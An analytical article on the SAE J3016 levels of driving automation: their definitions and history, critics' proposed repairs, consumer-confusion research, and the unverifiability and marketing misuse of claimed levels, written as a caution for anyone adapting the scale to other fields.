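# Limits of the SAE driving-automation levels as a model for other fields

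## What the SAE levels classify

The SAE levels are six categories, from 0 to 5, that describe how a driving feature splits the work of driving between a person and a machine. The person does all of the work at Level 0, the system takes on more at each level after that, and at Level 5 the system does all of it, on any road where a reasonably skilled person could drive. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, publishes the levels in standard J3016, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) since 2021. Carmakers, regulators and journalists use the levels as shorthand. Designers in other fields have adapted the pattern into numbered autonomy scales for surgical robots, AI agents and software that reasons about law.

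How well the SAE levels work as a model for another field depends on what they classify, which is narrower than their fame suggests. The current version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is 41 pages long, about 18 of them definitions. The levels are hard to understand without four of the terms it defines.

### The driving task, the fallback and the conditions

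The *dynamic driving task* is everything that must be done from moment to moment to drive a vehicle in traffic. SAE International excludes strategic choices, such as whether to make a trip, when to leave and which route to take. The task consists mainly of three subtasks. A person or system must steer to keep the car in its lane, control its speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and watch for and respond to events on the road. This third subtask, called "object and event detection and response", includes seeing a cyclist wobble, recognising that this matters, getting ready to brake, and braking. The full definition also includes planning manoeuvres, such as when to overtake, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals.

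A feature counts as driving automation only if it does some of this work on a sustained basis, meaning that it keeps working both during events around the car and between them. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so it is Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to events around the car. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, because it slows down when the car in front does.

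Even specialists can get this boundary wrong. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of how people use J3016, puts lane keeping assistance at Level 1 beside adaptive cruise control. SAE International lists lane keeping assistance among the features the scale excludes, because it intervenes only momentarily. Lane *centring*, which steers continuously, is Level 1. The paper describes a feature that keeps the car in the middle of its lane, so it probably means lane centring, and the similar names make the two easy to confuse.

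The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was built for. It is a separate job from driving, and a system that can drive may be unable to perform it. In one of SAE International's examples, a system driving a car through a traffic jam comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. It signals to the person in the driver's seat, who performs the fallback by taking the wheel and steering round the wreckage, and the trip continues. In another example, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault and performs the fallback itself by switching on its hazard lights, moving to the side of the road, parking and calling for help.

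The second example ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Typically, this means parking on the hard shoulder, but depending on the fault and the road, sometimes the best the vehicle can do is stop in its lane.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the maker designed a feature for, such as types of road, places, speeds, weather and time of day. One feature might work only on motorways in slow traffic and fair weather. Another might run a vehicle only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. The edges of a domain are not always sharp. A motorway feature that needs clear lane markings may continue through a short faded stretch by using its map and the vehicle ahead, then ask the person to take over if the markings stay faint.

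### The six levels

SAE International sorts driving-automation features by five criteria: whether the system steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, whether it also monitors the driving environment and responds to it, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether it is restricted to a limited operational design domain.

| Level and name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who performs the fallback | Conditions |
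|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
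| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Each level in the table differs from the previous one by a single answer. At Level 1 the system controls steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At Level 3 it also watches the road, at Level 4 it also handles the fallback, and at Level 5 it does all this without a limit on conditions. The steps up to Level 4 give the system more of the work, while the step to Level 5 only widens the conditions, so the scale combines who does the work and under what conditions into one number.

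The SAE levels give the person in the car one of three roles. At Levels 0, 1 and 2 they are the driver, and at Levels 1 and 2 they must also supervise the feature and step in whenever it gets something wrong. At Level 3 they are the *fallback-ready user*, who need not watch the road but must take over when the system sends a *request to intervene*. At Levels 4 and 5 they are a passenger. The design determines the expected role, so a driver who plays with a phone while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.

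At Level 3, the fallback-ready user must be receptive, which SAE International explains by comparison with a fire alarm that people notice without having listened for it. They must also react to a failure that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, even if the system does not ask them to take over. They are not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

A feature is Level 4 rather than Level 3 if the system can always perform the fallback itself. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, described to Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's own magazines, a system that pulls over by itself when it detects a fault, provided there is a hard shoulder. On a bridge without one, it needs the person to take over. That feature is Level 3, even if it rarely crosses such a bridge. The standard has no intermediate levels, and Wendling said "There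 are no in-betweens!" in rejecting the "Level 2+" label that suppliers use to advertise products.

"Unlimited" at Level 5 means that the system can manage whatever roads and weather a typically skilled driver could manage in its region of the world. It need not drive through a white-out or over glare ice; it would pull over and wait. A system able to drive on every road in the United States would also remain Level 5 if its maker disabled it at the Canadian border for legal or commercial reasons, because that limit would not reflect the technology's capability.

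### One car, one trip

An SAE level applies to a driving-automation feature, and only while that feature is switched on. One car may have several features at different levels. SAE International gives the example of a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level in use can therefore change during a single trip, such as a drive across a city to a shopping centre.

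A driver pulls out of her street at Level 0, with no driving automation engaged. On the main road she moves to Level 1 by turning on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a steady gap behind the car in front. She still steers, looks out for pedestrians, and brakes if the system lets the gap close on a bend.

On the motorway she turns on the assistant, and the system now steers as well. She does less with her hands and feet, but she is still fully the driver. The system may not recognise something that falls off the lorry ahead, so she has to watch for it. General Motors' Super Cruise is this kind of feature. It allowed hands-free driving when Wendling discussed it in 2021, and Wendling put it at Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. For the same reason, a camera checks that the driver is paying attention, and the feature switches itself off if they are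 not.

Traffic slows to a crawl near the city, and she turns on the traffic-jam feature. The feature is Level 3, so the system performs the entire dynamic driving task and she may take her eyes off the road. When the jam clears, the system sends a request to intervene, because free-flowing traffic is outside the feature's operational design domain. It keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts down her reading and takes the wheel, becoming the driver again. If she had not responded, the car might have braked to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as a fallback, so the ability to do it does not raise a car's level.

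At the shopping centre she gets out at the door and sends the car to find a space, so it is now operating at Level 4. If a sensor fails on the ramp, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without her, even if she is in a shop with her phone off.

The car has operated at five levels in one trip, possibly with much the same sensors and software throughout. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be correct only in the car park. SAE International therefore advises against terms like "autonomous vehicle", which describe the vehicle rather than the driving as automated. A complete description of a feature gives both its level and its operational design domain, such as Level 3 in dense traffic on motorways.

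The shortcut does no harm when a vehicle is built to be driven by its system alone, because the feature's level then describes the whole vehicle. A taxi of this kind can reasonably be called a Level 4 taxi. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026), an explainer on the technology site Engadget, uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the present-day example. Their passengers have no part in the driving, but the cars are not Level 5 because they operate only in the areas that the company serves.

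### What the levels are for

SAE International gives four purposes for standard levels. They clarify what role the human driver has, if any, while a feature is engaged. They help people who write laws, policies, regulations and standards decide which vehicles a rule covers. They give engineers a framework for specifications and technical requirements. They also make communication clearer and more stable, and their shorthand saves time.

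The levels deliberately do not grade the quality of a system. The committee wanted the document to be descriptive, so it imposes no requirements. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves and cannot fail. If a supposed Level 4 feature sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it should be classified as Level 3 rather than called unsafe or non-compliant. Wendling called the scheme a convention that "could be other than it is", and defended it as comprehensive and consistent.

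There is little evidence on whether the levels serve the four purposes in practice. Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven European experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry, then looked at media coverage, manufacturers' websites and owner's manuals. They concluded that manufacturers use the levels in publicity and to set rough goals for new models, but turn to specific features once development starts. Policymakers similarly use the levels to explain the technology to the public, but refer to particular functions and requirements when they draft rules. None of the manuals the researchers examined, for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Cadillac, BMW and others, used the levels. Seven volunteers at one conference cannot represent an industry, but if the pattern holds, the levels serve the fourth purpose well and the second and third only at the outset,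 and they are absent from the manuals where drivers would look up their own role.

Part of the trouble is that accounts of J3016's intended audience differ. The committee's guiding principles include usefulness to law, the media and public discourse as well as engineering, but Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public", for whom SAE produced a simplified chart. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier survey found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 model had reached the European market. The levels may have had little to do with that belief, since brand names such as "Autopilot" also encourage it, but they had clearly not prevented it.

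### Where the levels came from

The SAE levels grew out of legal research. In 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a report by Tom Gasser and colleagues on the legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation. The report sorted automation into levels. An SAE task force working on the same problem talked to the institute and largely adopted its levels. The task force added a sixth level, full driving automation, changed the names, and supplied supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task and the minimal risk condition.

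SAE International published the first version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, in January 2014, only as an Information Report. It defined only the top three levels in detail and described the lower ones as points of reference. Its stated aims, as listed in OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving levels of driving automation are defined*, included eliminating confusion and describing "a step-wise progression through the levels". The second aim seems to conflict with the 2021 text's warning that the numbers do not rank features.

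SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) had become a Recommended Practice, and its title had changed from "automated driving systems" to "driving automation systems." In the standard's vocabulary, an "automated driving system" is Level 3 or above, while a "driving automation system" can be anything from Level 1 up. The retitled standard covered driver support as well as driverless cars. Another edition followed in June 2018.

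*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes J3016 as starting with common technical vocabulary, later adding the roles of people, and in more recent editions covering fleet operations and remote assistance centres. On that account, the human role for which the levels are now best known became explicit only as the standard developed.

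A joint group that SAE and ISO formed in 2018 produced the 2021 edition. ISO sells its version as PAS 22736, which differs from SAE's only in number, name and small editorial points. The group removed some North American jargon and clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, especially for vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat. Wendling's example is a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in a control centre drives it past by remote control, that person is performing the fallback and the car is at Level 3. If the person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is at Level 4, although the two manoeuvres would look the same from the pavement.

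When it announced the edition, SAE International (2021) called J3016 the industry's most-cited reference for "driving automation capabilities". That phrase is looser than the standard itself, which sorts by who does what. Kim and colleagues report that in 2021 BASt began using a simpler scheme to explain automation to drivers, with three unnumbered modes: assisted, automated and autonomous.

The SAE definitions are being revised. DIN, Germany's national standards body, has a project entry titled *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, with a start date of 8 August 2023 and the planned number ISO/SAE CD TS 22736. "CD" stands for committee draft and "TS" for technical specification, a different class of ISO document from the present "publicly available specification". The standards seller iTeh, in its entry of the same title, lists the 2021 document as "to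 be revised" and dates that stage from June 2023 to 30 October 2025. In July 2026 ISO's own catalogue entry (2021) still showed the first edition as the published one, and in September the entry at BSI (2021), the British standards body, listed it as "Current, Under Review". No successor seems to have come out since. Anyone who builds a scale on the SAE levels now is copying definitions that their owners have decided to change, and should record which edition they used.

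## Separating what a system can do from what its user must do

The SAE levels describe how a car's maker has divided the driving between a system and a person, not how well the car drives. People hear that one car has a Level 2 feature and another has a Level 4 feature, and conclude that the second car drives better, which may be true but doesn't follow from the levels. A designer who copies the levels, from any edition, is likely to carry over this misreading.

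A system's *capability* is what it can do, how reliably, and in which conditions. A *supervision duty* is what a person must watch, check or correct while the system works. The two are easy to confuse because a more capable system often leaves its user with less to do. But a maker can require close supervision of a very capable system, or require none for a simple one.

In August 2021, after the car site Jalopnik ran an article calling Level 2 systems a dead end, readers objected that Tesla had to go through Level 2 to collect the data it would need for Level 5. Jalopnik replied in *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* (2021) that this misread the levels, which describe what a system requires of the driver and where it can operate. The same driving software could run a Level 2 feature and a Level 5 feature. A feature that can handle a failure only by calling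 on the person behind the wheel stays at Level 2, however well it drives.

### Two axes in one number

In section 6 of the 2021 edition, SAE International acknowledges that a level combines two independent things, the division of roles and the operating conditions. A maker could design adaptive cruise control to work only at high speeds, only at low speeds, or at all speeds, and the driver's job would be the same. For simplicity, the taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels of driving automation".

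A driving system can have a lower SAE level than another and still be harder to build, as SAE's own example shows. Driverless airport shuttles have existed for decades. They follow a fixed course, protected from the weather and separated from people and other vehicles by physical barriers. The shuttle is Level 4 because its system does all the driving and handles its own failures. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and sometimes in bad weather, has to handle far more, and SAE International says that it faces a significantly higher technological bar. Its level is lower only because it relies on a person to take over when prompted.

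Ranking the shuttle and the car by SAE level puts the shuttle ahead. That order is wrong for capability but right for the user's duty, since the person in the car has a duty and the shuttle's passengers have none.

SAE International calls a level together with its operational design domain a *usage specification*, but even this does not include reliability. A Level 2 feature that drifts out of its lane once a day is at the same level as one that drifts once a year, because the driver has the same job with both.

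### Names or ranks

In the heading of section 8.3, SAE International describes the levels as "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal". A nominal scale names categories, such as blood groups, without putting them in order as an ordinal scale does. SAE states that the sequence of numbers implies no hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2.

The same section forbids fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7 because they would make the division of roles unclear. A person riding at "Level 3.8" would not know whether she had to answer the system's request to take over.

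The heading of section 8.3 goes further than the text beneath it. The levels have an order, because the system's share of the work grows at each step up to Level 4. In the same conditions, a feature accurately labeled Level 4 can get the car to safety by itself, while a Level 3 feature cannot always do so. SAE International also describes the criteria in its summary table as minimum capabilities for each level. The level number therefore gives some information about capability when the conditions are the same. Readers go wrong when they use it to compare features built for different conditions, or treat the order as a sequence that every maker must follow.

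Specialists make the same extension. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, which J3016 lists among its references, states that higher levels include the functional capabilities of lower ones. The report came from a research project on the levels in which Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen took part (Tellis, *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*). *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) assumes that a Level 5 vehicle can also operate at Levels 1 to 4. This is not necessarily true, because a passenger cannot drive a shuttle at Level 1 if it has no steering wheel or pedals.

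Even people who correct misstatements about J3016 can slip into describing its levels as a ranking of capability. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent years correcting such misstatements. Yet in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) introduces the levels by saying that higher numbers indicate "more capable driving automation technology". SAE International itself writes of "lower" and "upper" levels, and explains that a Level 5 feature is not "demoted" to Level 4 when it meets one road it cannot handle.

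### A high number with a heavy duty

The airport shuttle is a simple system with a high SAE level. A system can also have a high level while a person has a great deal to do.

In section 8.2, SAE International bases a system's level on the design intended for production. Suppose a company is developing a driverless taxi that it intends to be Level 4. The prototype still makes mistakes, so a trained test driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road throughout, and takes over whenever something goes wrong. The prototype is Level 4 from its first day of road tests, and the need for a test driver does not make it Level 2.

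Without the test-vehicle rule, a company could present an experimental driverless system as ordinary driver assistance. Koopman calls this the "level two loophole" in a Streetsblog opinion piece, *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021). Companies that test Level 3 to 5 technology can try to avoid regulatory oversight by pointing to the human driver and claiming Level 2, but that claim is false under the rule.

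But the correct label can mislead people who know the definitions. A pedestrian, passenger or official who hears "Level 4" will conclude that nobody needs to watch the road, even though the test is acceptable only because a person is constantly watching. The level describes the maker's plan for the product, but people near the car need to know whether someone must watch the road now. Koopman proposes a separate category for road testing, with a specially trained safety driver, and explains that J3016 lacks one because it "classifies by intent rather than capability".

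Two features can also have the same SAE level and require the same of the driver while differing widely in capability. One Level 2 feature keeps a car in its lane on a motorway, while another turns at junctions, uses slip roads and responds to traffic lights. Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, proposes officially defining "Level 2+", a label that suppliers use and SAE rejects, as a Level 2 feature that can also move from one road to another at a junction or interchange. He names Tesla's Full Self-Driving as the leading example. He would regulate such features alongside Level 3 features because he expects drivers to stop paying attention to a system that hardly ever fails, a problem discussed in a later section.

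| Feature | SAE level | Conditions | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport shuttle on an enclosed track | 4 | Fixed course, no other traffic | Nothing |
| Feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather | 3 | Varied and unpredictable | Take over when asked |
| Prototype intended as Level 4, during road tests | 4 | Whatever the tests cover | Watch constantly and correct |
| Motorway lane centring with adaptive cruise control | 2 | A single road with simple traffic | Watch constantly and correct |
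| "Level 2+" feature that turns at junctions | 2 | Streets with crossings and traffic lights | Watch constantly and correct |

The shuttle and the prototype are at the same level, but their users have opposite duties. The last three features in the table span two levels, although they require the same thing of the user.

### The critics and their repairs

The best-known critics agree that the levels mislead people, but they disagree about what is wrong and how to repair it.

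Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's early self-driving cars, objects to classifying driving automation by the human's role. Templeton (2018), in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, compares it to defining the horseless carriage by what the horse did. (NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, published its own levels before adopting SAE's.) He also argues that the numbered chart amounted to a prediction that companies would build the levels in order, and that it presented driver assistance as the foundation of driverless cars, when he considers them different technologies.

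The levels did not arrive in numerical order, which supports Templeton. By his account, the first vehicle in commercial use was a low-speed shuttle with no controls for its passengers, which would be Level 4. Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later and used entirely different technology, and Audi announced a Level 3 traffic-jam feature after that. Prototypes that would count as Level 4 had completed races organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005 and 2007. Templeton also believes the levels played a small part in recent Tesla deaths, by encouraging drivers to think their cars were almost driverless. He offers no evidence from the crashes, and puts much of the blame for the public's confusion on carmakers.

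Templeton would keep the operating conditions and drop most of the roles. He would move Levels 0 to 2 into a separate document on driver assistance, and replace Levels 3 to 5 with a short list of operating domains, such as motorways or slow city streets. Level 3 would become a domain that the car has to leave while moving, with a person ready to take over at its edge. He writes that SAE added its warning against reading the level numbers as an ordering partly at his urging, and that the warning was "not enough".

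Stayton and Stilgoe, whose 2020 critique Kim and colleagues summarise, argue that the scale encourages people to believe that automation increases in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work, and that more of it is better. They also find too little in the standard about cooperation between people and machines, or about the roads, infrastructure and settings in which a system operates. In haptic shared control, for example, the driver and the system are designed to steer at the same time, so the task can't be assigned to just one of them. Templeton's operating domains would not meet this objection, because the objection concerns how the standard divides work between the driver and the system. It matters to anyone borrowing the scale for a field in which people and software pass work back and forth.

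Koopman's complaint is nearly the reverse of Templeton's. He thinks the levels tell drivers too little about their role. He separates driving from being responsible for its safety. In what he calls "supervised" operation, the vehicle drives and the human is responsible for safety. He also counts jobs that J3016 leaves out, such as buckling children into their seats, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. He would keep the SAE levels for engineers and use his own terms with consumers and legislators.

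In November 2022 Koopman predicted that carmakers would describe their plans as a move from Level 2 to 3 to 4, and called it a common mistake to treat the levels as a "progressive ladder". If a company planned its products that way, the mistake would affect what it built as well as what its customers believed.

Liza Dixon, a human-machine interaction researcher, largely agrees with the standard and disagrees with the people who quote it. In posts from March 2021, reported by The Next Web (2021), she reproduced section 8.3 to explain why the levels are not a "race". She pointed out that a reader could take "L2+" to mean Level 2 and higher, an advanced Level 2, or simply "Level 2 too". In *Autonowashing*, Dixon (2020) had already named the practice of overstating what vehicle automation can do. Her definition, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, covers the gap between how marketing and the media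 present a system and its actual technical capabilities and "human supervision needs". She therefore treats understating the user's duty to supervise as a separate fault from overstating the system's capability. She expects manufacturers to do most of the work of correcting these faults.

### What drivers made of the definitions

If the standard defines roles clearly and the trouble comes from people using its terms loosely, people who read its definitions should be able to work out their duty. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab tested this with Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. They reported the results in a white paper, *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018), and a shorter conference paper, *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

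In an online survey in July 2018, 111 people read SAE's names and definitions for the six levels, and another 181 read plainer ones that the researchers had written. For each type of automation, respondents ticked the tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. The researchers gave a point for each box correctly ticked or left blank.

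The average score was 2.77, which Seppelt and colleagues call a low to moderate understanding. The maximum is five points in the white paper and four in the conference paper, though both report the same averages. The result is poor on either scale, since ticking boxes at random would average 2.5 out of five or 2 out of four.

The plainer wording helped in some places and hurt in others. The table compares each SAE term with the researchers' best-scoring alternative.

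| SAE term | Alternative | Alternative's average score | Which group scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (0) | Intervention technology | 3.05 | SAE |
| Driver assistance (1) | Assisted driving | 3.52 | Alternative |
| Partial driving automation (2) | Supervised driving | About 2.6 | No significant difference |
| Conditional driving automation (3) | Self-driving test vehicle | About 2.5 | Alternative |
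| High driving automation (4) | Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | SAE |
| Full driving automation (5) | Driverless | 3.06 | No significant difference |

The alternative to Level 3 was not really equivalent, because it described a test vehicle under professional supervision and so had a different correct answer. "Supervised driving", the counterpart of Level 2, states the duty more plainly than "partial driving automation" but did no better. That is discouraging, because a driver's misunderstanding is more dangerous at Level 2 than in any of the other five types, since the car steers itself but still needs watching.

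The lowest score was for "conditional self-driving", probably in part because of the question itself. The definition described technology that does all the driving in limited conditions, "e.g., highway only", so the correct answer was that the person would do none of the tasks. A respondent who ticked "steer" because she would have to drive home from the motorway was right about the trip, but she lost a mark because the researchers were asking about the feature, not the vehicle.

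Seppelt and colleagues recruited respondents through notices on university research websites, and the average age was over 60, so the scores may not represent drivers in general. The survey also did not test the central criticism of the levels, because the names and definitions that respondents read did not include level numbers and nobody asked them which car would drive better. The survey does show that this group often could not work out their duty from the definitions, whether engineers or human-factors researchers had written them.

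People in both groups did best at the ends of the scale. Seppelt and colleagues therefore suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". Driving would cover technology designed for someone in the driver's seat, and riding would cover technology meant to work with no driver in the vehicle. They also argued that automation adds tasks as well as removing them, such as checking the system's performance and deciding when to use it, and that the subtasks of driving cannot be cleanly separated. At Level 2, for example, the driver has to respond to hazards while the system steers and brakes, but responding to a hazard usually means steering or braking.

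The proposal is attractive, but the researchers did not test it, and the dividing line is not obvious. Their definition counts Level 3 as driving because someone must be ready in the seat. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, draws a similar contrast on top of the six levels but puts the line elsewhere. It says that people are driving whenever "driver support" features are on, and not driving when "automated driving" features are on, even in the driver's seat. J3016 uses those names for Levels 1 and 2 and Levels 3 to 5, so a person at Level 3 is driving according to the AgeLab but not according to PAVE. Both classifications leave out that this person may look away but must respond when called.

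Later research has not settled how well the public understands the levels. A 2021 survey by the market researcher J.D. Power, with an MIT consortium and PAVE, asked people to choose among seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". Those who thought they knew most about the technology scored worse than others. Writing in Streetsblog, Koopman called the results essentially meaningless because SAE deprecates the term "self-driving" and reserves "full" for Level 5, while the survey accepted a description of Level 4 as correct. He questioned whether the average consumer could understand the terms if three specialist organisations could get them wrong.

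### How much of the confusion comes from readers

Defenders of the levels can fairly reply that the J3016 standard already contains what the critics want, since it sets out the user's role at every level and states that a Level 2 driver supervises. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that people who are expected to pay attention are still driving. In Fernández Llorca's summary, the system assists the driver at Levels 1 and 2, the driver assists the system at Level 3, and the person is a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. He acknowledges the criticism but still considers the levels "a very solid basis" that should be improved rather than replaced.

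Brand names, which SAE does not choose, also mislead people. In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that system names can give drivers the wrong idea of how attentive they must be. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that four in ten commercial vehicles used the word "pilot" for Level 2 functions. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, notes that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between a supervised system and a driverless one.

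This reply works better for Levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 than for Level 3, where even careful readers disagree. Koopman classifies Level 3 as supervised operation because he reads it as requiring the user to be ready to take over without notice. SAE International expects the user to take over without notice only after a failure that anyone in the seat would feel. The Jalopnik column, which was written to correct misunderstandings, suggests that a Level 3 system must be able to leave active traffic lanes before handing over control, but J3016 does not require this.

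The reply is weakest on the labels. "Partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" sound like grades of quality. "Full" is especially confusing because a Level 4 system already performs the full driving task. In J3016, the word means that the system can also do this wherever a skilled driver could. Calling a driverless city taxi "fully automated" is correct in ordinary English, but SAE International says the phrase "is incorrect and should be avoided".

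The numbers 0 to 5 and the word "level" add to the impression that the scale is a progression. The Next Web compared the levels to those of a video game, which players work through to reach the last one. Jalopnik would have preferred a word like "class". SAE could have used the more neutral "category", since the 2021 edition already heads each definition "Level or Category". SAE warns against reading the levels as a progression, but it shares responsibility when people do so because its labels suggest that reading.

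Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the numbers by giving two groups the same definitions, one with ascending numbers and the other with unordered names, and asking both which car drives better and what they would have to do in each. The AgeLab results suggest that removing the numbers would not be enough to make drivers' duties clear. Kim and colleagues recommend that future taxonomies either avoid numbered labels or make it much more obvious, in words and graphics, that the categories are not ranks. They add that designing a clearly better taxonomy is difficult.

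Someone adapting the SAE levels to another field has an easier task than SAE, because nobody has learned the new labels yet. Each label can state the user's duty directly, such as "a person checks every result before use", with the conditions written beside it. While a product is on trial, its label should describe what the person has to do during the trial.

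## Checking a claimed level

However well a label is written, someone must decide which products get it, and for the SAE levels that is the maker. SAE International describes levels as "Assigned, Rather than Measured" in the heading of section 8.2. The maker chooses a level based on what it knows of the feature's design, development and testing, and uses the level to tell everyone else how the user and the system are meant to share the work.

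An independent laboratory can show that a maker's fuel consumption figure is wrong by repeating the test, but nobody can check a claimed automation level this way. SAE International says it is not possible to specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify the level of a feature at Level 3 or above.

### Why tests do not settle a level

Suppose a company calls its driverless taxi Level 4. A sensor fails, the taxi stops in a busy lane, and an employee in a control centre drives it to the kerb by remote control. The taxi is Level 4 with a fault if the company designed it to reach safety by itself, but Level 3 and working as intended if the company was counting on the employee. The passenger sees the same thing either way, and could find out which it was only from the company's design documents and staffing plans.

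A faultless test drive would not prove that a system is Level 4. A Level 4 system must be able to perform the fallback whenever it is needed, and testers can only cause the failures they think of. A faultless drive also does not move a Level 2 feature to a higher level, because its driver still has to catch whatever goes wrong.

Poor performance by the system or the user doesn't automatically lower a level. In one of SAE International's examples, a person using a Level 3 feature has fallen asleep and can no longer respond to a request to intervene. She is still the fallback-ready user, because the design gives her that role. But poor performance can lower a level if it leads to a change in the design. If a company finds that its Level 4 taxis often need rescuing and hires people to rescue them routinely, the design now relies on those people, which makes the taxis Level 3.

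J3016 imposes no requirements, so a maker that claims the wrong level does not violate it. SAE International expects makers to explain a feature's capabilities and limits in places such as the owner's manual. But manuals may not mention the level, so a buyer checking a claimed level may have to work it out from the instructions.

### Selling high and answering low

Manufacturers have reason to suggest a high level to buyers and to claim a low one after a crash. In *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026), a columnist at the Chinese newspaper *Economic Daily* (经济日报) accuses some carmakers of deliberately blurring the limits of Level 2 features so they can charge more. More than 70% of new passenger cars in China have Level 2 features.

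The same column describes two recent convictions. In one, a driver had set the cruise assistance to 110 km/h and was looking at a phone when the car killed a passer-by who had just rescued someone from an overturned van. The court sentenced the driver to 21 months in prison. In the other, a car with its navigation assistance switched on killed a motorist who was setting out a warning triangle. The court noted that the Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles. It still convicted the driver and imposed a suspended sentence of 11 months, since watching for such obstacles is the driver's job at Level 2.

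*卖车时叫“智能驾驶”，出事后为什么只剩“辅助驾驶”？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains why a system sold as "intelligent driving" becomes mere "assisted driving" after an accident. It attributes this to layout as much as wording. Makers put the capability in the headline and the limits in small print at the foot of the page, so each sentence can pass legal review while the page as a whole still misleads.

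A low level does not always protect the maker. In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). SAE International does not allocate legal liability, and each country's law determines how far the user's duty to supervise excuses the company.

### Plus signs and decimals

A seller can suggest both levels at once by adding something to the lower number. "Level 2+" has already grown to "L2++", as in Just Auto's *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality* (2026). In *车主被智驾话术骗惨，宣传是准L3，出事故就是L2* (2026), the self-published Chinese columnist 柏铭007 lists "L2+++", "L2.9" and "quasi-L3" among the terms that salespeople use for Level 2 products.

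SAE International's ban on fractional levels keeps the user's duty clear. It also rules out descriptions that make a feature sound more capable than its level. If a Level 3 feature can bring the car to a minimal risk condition in most foreseeable situations but not all, calling it a "partial" Level 4 feature would violate the definitions. A driver at "Level 2.9" would have all the duties of a driver at Level 2, although the decimal might show how rarely the system needs its user.

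The plus sign in "Level 2+" gives some information about capability, but a seller can put that in words beside the level, such as "Level 2, including junctions and traffic lights".

### Tesla's names in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, acted against Tesla by comparing what the company told buyers with what its cars could do, and did not need SAE levels to do so. Starting in May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That description matches Level 4 or 5 in J3016. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles then or in December 2025.

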